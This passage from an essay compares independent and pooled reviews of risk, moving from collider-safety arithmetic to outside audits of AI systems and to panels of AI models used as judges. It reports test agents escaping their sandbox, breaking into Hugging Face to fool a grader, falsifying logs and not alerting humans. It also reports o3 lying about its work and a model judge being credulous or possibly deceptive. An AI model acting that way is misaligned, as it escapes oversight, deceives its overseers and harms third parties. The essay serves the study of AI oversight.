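| One argument that gives 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10^12 |
| The same argument, refined to give 1 in 10^50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10^12 |
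| One argument, after a checker who catches 90% of flaws finds none | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^13 |
| Two arguments, with the second flawed in one of ten cases where the first is | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^13 |
| Two arguments whose flaws are independent | 1 in a million | 1 in 10^15 |

Refining the estimate makes the number look far more reassuring but doesn't reduce the risk. In this example, a checker or a second line of argument reduces it at least tenfold. Two arguments help most when their flaws are independent, but physicists who trained together and use the same theories may well make the same mistake. Kent noted that even the limits from cosmic rays relied on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could weaken both the theoretical and the cosmic-ray arguments.

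The calculation multiplies the chances that the arguments are flawed, not the risk estimates themselves. Calogero attributed the mistake of multiplying risk estimates to an eminent colleague. If theory gives a 50% chance of drawing a black ball from a box, and past draws also suggest 50%, the chance is still 50%. Multiplying the two estimates would wrongly give 25%.

Arguments that look simple can also fail. Calogero thought that straightforward calculations definitely excluded black holes at RHIC, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's dismissal of the possibility. This weakened one reason for ruling out black holes at RHIC, but it did not mean that the collider could make one, let alone a dangerous one.

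One objection is that nobody knows the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Raising that chance from one in a billion to one in a thousand would raise the overall risk in the first row of the table to one in a million, or 6,000 expected deaths, and hardly any new experiment could go ahead. A critic could block almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses. The Brookhaven panel similarly argued in its revised paper that refuting a limit on the risk does not make the disaster any more likely.

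This objection is a good reason to distrust the totals in the table, but it matters less for choosing how to review a danger. Whether the unknown figure is one in a billion or 1 in 1,000, a second argument with independent flaws still reduces the total a thousandfold, and adding decimal places to the estimate doesn't help. The advice changes only when the estimated risk is large compared with the chance of a flaw. If careful engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning is flawed adds at most a tenth to the risk, and they would do better to improve the estimate or fix the seals.

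## Outside reviews of AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Reviewers of AI systems now have a real accident to study, with detailed records of what the systems did, whereas the physicists who reviewed colliders had to reason about an accident that had never happened. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the dangers of AI, published another.

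### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one problem, sometimes for days. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to one another, but many found a way to leave messages in a shared software store, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

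OpenAI's technical report describes how OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in, and had also found the address of an OpenAI server. In theory, pooling helps most when each party holds part of the answer, as the two companies did here. They connected the two events on the day they shared their findings.

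Both reports came out on 26 August. METR and Redwood did not write separately. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist investigated together inside OpenAI's offices and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also posted. The incident therefore had one pooled outside review and one internal review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, set the two side by side. They differ in scope and in their account of the agents' motives:

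| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, but mostly from 7 July |
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Evidence | Its own systems, staff and training records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Main subject | How the break-in happened, why OpenAI missed it, what it will change | How the agents cooperated and what they were reasoning about |
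| Why the agents attacked | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

### What a reader of one report would have missed

The METR and Redwood report contains little about how OpenAI missed the danger. OpenAI's own account begins in May, when agents in training first left messages for one another. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using these messages and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked the software store offline, and investigators found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents began the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach. Axios made these missed signs the headline of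 its story, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI also described how training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and what agents did inside its own network as late as 19 July. It deserves some credit for publishing these embarrassing facts. But its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the causes that lay in training, the quality of its safeguards and its handling of the incident, so no outsider who published a report had checked this part of its account.

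OpenAI's report described how the agents broke in but gave much less detail about how they behaved. METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task, and some expressed ethical doubts, but this rarely stopped them. METR and Redwood found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of the agents did so. They also described the agents' instructions, which told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the prompt.

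The reports also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July, when Hugging Face published its own investigation. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for getting the answer improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

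METR and Redwood probably had better evidence on this question, because they could read the reasoning the agents wrote during the attack. Hugging Face could see only what its intruder did, and copying files about a test looks much the same whether the goal is to get the answers or the marking scheme. The accounts may also describe different moments. The agents began looking for material on Hugging Face on 8 July, when many of their messages were still about real solutions, and the attack came three days later.

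The difference matters for prevention. If agents are looking for answers, a developer can keep the answers off any server they might reach, but this would do nothing about agents that already have the answers and are trying to hide how they got them. The reports agree that removing impossible problems might help more. An agent has no honest way to pass such a problem, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems and that these 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another.

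The reports also conflict on falsified records. OpenAI wrote that agents had tried to falsify records of their actions, but that it had not observed any attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and Redwood found falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, though all were small tests. The two statements may refer to different logs or to different kinds of tampering. Someone who read only one of the reports would not know about the discrepancy.

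### How separate the reports were

OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report. OpenAI read and commented on several drafts of the assessment, and METR and Redwood changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI could therefore consider their account of the agents' motives before publishing its own. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they had no chance to respond to its account beforehand.

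Both reports also relied on records that OpenAI kept. METR and Redwood originally planned a two-day visit. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. On a second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of the messages about the attack came from agents outside this set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back to study a new set, which covered a little over 90%.

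The additional transcripts changed the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others, and that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their records. A second team with the same first 285 transcripts would probably have missed both facts, even if it had never spoken to METR or Redwood, so better access was more useful in this case than a second opinion on incomplete evidence.

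The terms also limited what the investigators could publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR and Redwood had to paraphrase the rest. They could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and wrote that it had not, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

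The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises what METR considers a full inquiry. Such an inquiry would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The investigators had six days on site, and neither question was in scope.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for these restrictions. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The Board lets airlines and manufacturers help collect the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but excludes them from its analysis. The same arrangement for OpenAI would have kept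 the pooling that connected the two companies' evidence, but outsiders would have drawn the conclusions and decided what to publish.

One of the three investigators also published a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and said that its opinions were not those of an employer or the other investigators. Like Feynman's appendix, it gives readers one member's view alongside the joint report, but the author did not have to get it into the report first.

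### A joint pilot inside OpenAI

During the same weeks, METR and Redwood worked together on another review at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and issued them devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

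OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the exercise ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in the incident investigation, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Pooling was a reasonable choice for two researchers with only three weeks. They could explain to each other what they had learned about an unfamiliar system, and OpenAI's staff had to answer most questions only once. But readers of a joint report can't tell who found what unless the researchers first list their findings separately.

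### Four evaluators with different subjects

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes some of the terms. All four will work inside OpenAI, but each has its own focus, so they will largely divide the review among themselves.

Apollo, which tests models for deception, will send a team of six for four months. The team will assess whether a model could secretly work against its developer and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI's case rests on four claims: training did not encourage this behavior, demanding tests do not trigger it, models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and their reasoning would reveal it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly monitor and debug training runs.

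This division lets the reviewers cover more questions but gives up most of the checking that separate review provides. If Apollo finds no sign of subversion in the records of internal use, that is reassuring only if subversion would have shown in the models' reasoning. If Apollo is wrong about the reasoning, it may also be wrong about the records. Another team studying the same question by a different method might catch the mistake. Goodfire comes closest to doing this because it examines what happens inside a model instead of what the model writes, but checking Apollo's conclusions is not its main task.

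Dividing the work among four teams also rules out an estimate based on overlapping findings, and it leaves the gaps between subjects that Mill warned about. OpenAI could recover some of what it loses by asking two of the teams to assess the same claim separately. It already has to prepare models, training data and staff for Apollo, so making them available to a second team would take much less work than starting again.

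Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI instead described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. More access would let each team examine its own subject more deeply, but would not by itself lead any two teams to check the same thing.

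OpenAI has used divided review before. In April 2025, METR and Apollo each tested the company's o3 model before or around its release. METR spent three weeks testing o3 and found that it cheated in about 1–2% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one case, o3 falsified its program's running time. Apollo put o3 in situations that might tempt a model to deceive, and found that it used a tool it had agreed not to use, then gave a false explanation. The teams did not check each other's findings, but both caught the model misrepresenting what it had done. Divided reviewers can therefore support the same general concern, even if they cannot confirm each other's measurements.

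### Rival developers, governments and single evaluators

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly released models, and in August they published their results in parallel. Each company chose its own tests. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which made them less likely to give wrong answers but also less useful.

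The two companies reviewed different models, so neither could confirm or contradict the other's new findings. But each model now had results from both its maker and a competitor. A competitor has little reason to overlook a flaw, though it may exaggerate one, or be lenient because its own models are being examined at the same time. Each company published under its own name, so readers could see its criticism in its own words.

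In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Each ran its own tests of the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They then published a joint report that kept their results separate by identifying which institute had done what. In a joint exercise in July 2025, institutes from several countries tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading those on cybersecurity. The main purpose of the exercise was to compare and improve test methods, so it gives little evidence about whether separate or pooled review finds more dangers.

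A single evaluator can also examine several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then the public one. One evaluator can compare companies by the same standard, which four evaluators with different methods could not easily do. But if METR's method overlooks something, that affects the results for all four companies.

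METR has also reviewed safety assessments that developers wrote about their own models. METR's *Featured Research* lists three such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first, METR broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible, but published its disagreements with parts of the argument. Readers can therefore see a dispute that a joint report might have played down. However, a reviewer who starts from the developer's argument may consider only the dangers that the developer thought of.

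### What developers can keep out of print

The value of a separate report depends on how much of it reaches readers. METR's terms have varied from one review to the next, even with the same company:

| Review | Reviewers | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR | Companies decided which non-public evidence METR could release, but had no editorial control |
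| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | METR and Redwood | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the reviewers could say whether this affected their conclusions |
| Monitoring pilot, October 2026 | METR and Redwood | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose this |
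| Subversion assessment, agreed November 2026 | Apollo | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

The terms of the risk report come from METR's own summary, and those of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation come from a note that METR (2026) attached to its results. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

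Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions matters because readers can otherwise mistake a gap for a clean result. Under the terms of the monitoring pilot, readers of the summary cannot tell whether the reviewers found nothing about some part of the system or OpenAI removed what they found. Having three separate evaluators would not solve this if they had all accepted the same terms. The developer might delete the differences between their summaries, and readers would then find the agreement reassuring.

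### The practical case for one team or several

Developers most often object to outside evaluators on grounds of secrecy. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear evaluators inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. Each additional evaluator adds to this risk, so secrecy is a good reason to hire fewer of them. It is a weaker reason to pool the ones hired, because evaluators who share everything all learn every secret, while those who work separately on limited material may each learn only some.

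The shortage of qualified reviewers is a better argument for pooling. METR took part in the incident investigation, the monitoring pilot, the November agreements, the o3 tests and the Frontier Risk Report, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. Three investigators wrote the 91-page incident report. They had to build their own tools for reading transcripts and reconstructing when each action took place, and they relied heavily on AI models for the analysis. If they had worked separately, each would have had to build the same tools in the same six days, leaving less time to use them.

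When evaluators are scarce and the same organisation appears in most reviews, a mistake in its methods can recur in all of them. A developer that cites METR's views on three occasions has less evidence than one that cites three organisations with different methods, assuming they are about equally capable. Less experienced evaluators may give worse results at first, but the field won't have more evaluators to choose from unless somebody hires them.

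Giving a second team the same access takes extra time and money, but less than it seems. OpenAI's researchers spent time during an emergency answering questions and assembling transcripts. A second team would have had its own questions, but the slow part was working out which transcripts were relevant. Once OpenAI had done that, it could have copied them for another team with almost no extra work. OpenAI also provided free model access worth about $400,000 and would have had to provide as much again, which is a large sum for a non-profit but not for OpenAI.

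The best argument for separate reviews is that people with different backgrounds notice different things. Hugging Face's engineers documented the intrusion from the evidence in their own systems. OpenAI's staff could trace it back through their network and training records, and METR and Redwood, which specialise in how AI models behave, concentrated on the agents' reasoning. If they had all needed to agree on a single text, they might have resolved their disagreement about motives by comparing evidence. Or they might have settled on a vague sentence about "cheating" that they could all sign, and OpenAI would have had the strongest negotiating position because it controlled most of the records.

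However, evaluators who work together may have more bargaining power before the review begins. If each negotiates alone, a developer can choose the one that accepts the weakest terms. A group could refuse to work without the right to disclose redactions. Its members could agree on minimum terms of access and publication and still investigate and report separately.

### Whether any rule requires a second reviewer

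The laws and codes that mention outside evaluation of AI models mostly address whether it happens at all. In the passages quoted earlier, neither the European Union's code of practice nor Illinois's SB 315 calls for two reports on the same model. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much they used third-party evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and, according to the Associated Press, provides for an external auditor.

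France offers a precedent in financial auditing, where it has long required companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint two independent auditors. The auditors divide the work, review each other's part and sign a joint opinion, so the arrangement combines divided and pooled review. Researchers still disagree about whether it improves audits. A law that only required two evaluators for each AI model could produce the same arrangement. To get two separate opinions, legislators would have to require both evaluators to examine the same claims, and each to submit its findings before reading the other's.

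## Panels of AI models as reviewers

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had AI models do most of the reading, because many of the agents' transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR thinks that covering that much material in the time available would have been infeasible without AI. Evaluators face the same problem on a smaller scale when a safety test produces thousands of answers and someone has to decide which are harmful. They often give this work to a model, called a **judge**.

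Using several AI models as judges makes it easy to keep reviews separate, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Each model sees only what the evaluator shows it, so it can't defer to a senior colleague whose opinion it hasn't seen. Many companies offer suitable models, and a second opinion from one costs far less than a second team of experts. But models that learned from much the same text may share many mistakes. Knight and Leveson found that errors weren't independent in programs that students had written separately.

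### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on four tasks of 1,000 items each. The majority's answer counted as the panel's. In two of the tasks, each model read a pair of statements and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, it chose which of two explanations fitted a short story better. A hundred people had already labelled every item in these three tasks, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. In the fourth, which is closest to what evaluators use AI judges for, the models picked the better of two AI responses.

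| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Predicted accuracy with independent votes | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of statements, first set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Pairs of statements, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Explanations of a story | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Better of two AI responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three tasks and roughly tied with it on the other. This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because an evaluator can't tell which judge is best without already having the answers. On the first task, the panel still did better than a judge picked at random, which would have been right about 68% of the time. But for six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have made the panel more accurate on this task.

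Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. In the first task, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. An evaluator who sees nine judges clear a transcript could easily be far too confident in the result.

Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since people disagreed about many of the items, but the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also argues that item difficulty explains little of the shortfall in accuracy, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. An item can be easy for people and hard for every model, in which case Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that the models will fail on it together. The experiment therefore shows that the judges failed together,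 but not how much of this came from items that are hard for models in general.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a test of legal knowledge from October 2026, found a similar pattern with more models. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them.

This favours the any-reviewer rule in a search for flaws, where a person can check whatever a single judge reports. But when nobody can check the answers, it hardly matters that at least one model was right. In Kohli's first task, at least one judge was right on 94.9% of the 1,000 items, while nine random guesses among the three labels would include the right one about 97% of the time.

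### What makes models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors across far more models. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked only at the questions both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human test-takers would presumably also agree more often than chance.

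Models agreed more in their errors if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture, were similar in size or were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, pairs from the same company agreed about two percentage points more, while pairs in which both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more than an average pair. A developer that replaces its judges with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer errors, but the whole panel will share a larger proportion of those that remain. Part of the link with accuracy could come from questions whose official answer is wrong, because good models will agree on the right answer and be marked as making the same error.

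Model names are a poor guide to which models are alike. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

A judge can also share errors with the model it is grading. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each company mark other models' answers, using its own answers as the key. Each judge scored weaker models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake itself. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models stronger than themselves. In a safety test, a judge that doesn't recognise that an instruction is dangerous will pass another model that gives it.

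### Discussion among models

Developers can also pool models by having them read and reply to one another's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared this with simple voting in *Debate or Vote*. They gave five copies of a small model the same questions from seven sets, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. In one arrangement, the copies answered once and the majority answer won. In the others, each copy saw some or all of the other copies' answers and revised its own for two to five rounds before the copies voted.

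A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B was right 72% of the time on average. Voting without discussion raised this to 77%, and the best form of discussion raised it only to 74%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62% for a single copy, 72% for voting and 70% for the best form of discussion. In the worst arrangement, a central copy gathered the others' answers and wrote the new one, and both models were less accurate than a single copy working alone. Becker and colleagues had found that human crowds were also more likely to go wrong when one person was connected to everyone else.

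Discussion can make a panel of models less accurate, and the clearest example is arithmetic. A single copy of Qwen was right 81% of the time, but its mistakes were scattered, so a vote among five copies was right 99% of the time. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the final vote was right 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after five. The copies had picked up one another's mistakes, so the vote could no longer cancel them out.

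Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model that treats each copy's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy draws a ball to answer, then adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it hears. The share of balls with the right colour rises in some urns and falls in others, but on average it stays the same. Discussion therefore makes the copies agree more without making them more accurate on average. The model assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, which advocates of debate would dispute. Still, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly flat over the rounds, much as the model predicts.

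Discussion did slightly better than voting alone in some cases. On medical questions, Qwen scored two points higher with its best form of discussion, and it kept a similar advantage when the copies received roles such as "doctor" and "psychologist". These differences are small enough to be chance. In another experiment, Choi and colleagues stopped any copy that had reached the right answer from changing it, and average accuracy rose to about 83%. This method requires knowing the answers, but the result suggests that discussion could be useful if an outside check, such as running the code or checking a log, kept the group from abandoning correct findings.

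How the group reaches its decision also matters. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that requiring agreement improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tasks, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tasks.

Choi and colleagues mostly used small models that are now well out of date. A larger Qwen model did about equally well with voting and with the better forms of discussion on the two question sets they tested. More importantly, every copy had the same information, so these experiments, like those on software inspections, did not test pooling where it should help most, which is when reviewers have different information.

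### Programs written by AI models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, the entry test and a run of one million further inputs. They asked agents running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test.

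Of the 48 accepted programs, 27 never failed on any of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 58% of pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different company's agent made little difference, since the figure was still 55% for pairs written by different agent systems.

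Most of these programs contained the same geometrical mistake. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Some others compared angles in a way that failed under the specification's rounding rule, much as some of the students' programs had.

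Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that combining programs is worthwhile. When they took the majority output of every possible set of three programs, average failures fell from 387 per million inputs to 131. However, one program failed 10,469 times and accounted for over half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Much of the gain thus came from outvoting that program, which is useful when nobody knows which program is bad. Voting did much less to correct the mistake that many programs shared.

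*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, so its results do not rely on a single specification. A single program that had passed a basic check was fully correct 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five was fully correct 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest or smallest values that a problem permits, than on ordinary ones. If AI judges behave the same way, a panel will be least useful on the unusual cases that a safety review most needs to catch.

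### A reviewer that believes its subject

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts. Sol was also one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face, though about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model. METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked a second Sol agent to review the same behaviour, and its assessment was even less accurate. It replied that the first agent may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

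Judges with correlated errors fail on the same items, though not necessarily in anyone's favour, while a credulous judge errs towards the account given by the agent under review. Even a single judge can be credulous, and adding more judges would not fix the problem. If an agent's written reasoning makes an attack sound authorised, it may persuade a whole panel, including models that seldom make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. Evaluators can find correlated errors by comparing several judges' answers with a known key. To find credulity, they could show a judge the same actions with and without the agent's explanation and see whether its verdict changes. METR describes examples but didn't run such a test, so nobody can tell from its report how often Sol was misled.

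METR could not rule out a third possibility, that Sol deliberately misled the investigators. Sol had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity during the incident, and reading about that cooperation might have encouraged more of it. The investigators saw no specific sign of deliberate deception but weren't confident that they would have noticed it. Some of Sol's other errors were more ordinary, such as leaving out a large amount of data in one analysis and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets in another.

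### Which remedies researchers have measured

The obvious remedy is to use models from different developers. In Kohli's experiment this achieved almost nothing, because models from different companies were nearly as correlated as models from the same one, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines. Mixing models helped more with programs:

| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
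| One judge from each developer | Kohli | 1.93 effective votes from seven judges, against 2.18 from all nine |
| Reworded instructions | Kohli | 2.17 effective votes |
| Asking judges to reason step by step | Kohli | 1.94 effective votes |
| Established ways of weighting votes | Kohli | Closed at most 11% of the shortfall in accuracy |
| Five programs from different models | Nogueira and colleagues | 44% of the possible gain, against 24% with one model |
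| Five programs from different prompts | Nogueira and colleagues | 44% of the possible gain, against 42% with one prompt |

Overall, however, sets of five programs from one model were 94% reliable, compared with 91% for sets from different models, probably because the strongest models supplied more of the single-model sets. The quality of the reviewers can matter more than their variety, as it did in the software inspections at AT&T.

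The instructions in these tests differed mainly in wording or style. No test had one judge argue that a transcript was dangerous and another defend it, an arrangement Calogero had proposed for physicists. METR's investigators got somewhat better results by changing their instructions but did not measure the improvement.

Giving judges different evidence is more promising in principle, but none of these experiments tried it. One judge could read only the commands an agent ran, another only its private reasoning, and a third only the server's logs. The reasoning could not mislead a judge that never saw it, but that judge might also miss the agent's purpose, so someone would have to compare the three judges' findings.

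Human reviewers are the remaining option. Kohli estimated that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the first three tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. But Kohli drew the labels at random from the hundred that people had given each item, which ignores any habits that particular people share, and judged them against the majority of those same hundred labels, so the real advantage may be smaller. Kohli left open whether panels that mix people and models would do better. The Swedish breast screening trial that added software to two radiologists is encouraging, but the radiologists in that trial looked at every image themselves.

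METR's investigators tried to check Sol's work by hand, but it had produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the underlying messages were hard to understand without their context, so the investigators often had to defer to it. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. A person with less time can still read a random sample of the original transcripts, including some that no model flagged, to get a rough idea of how much the models are missing.
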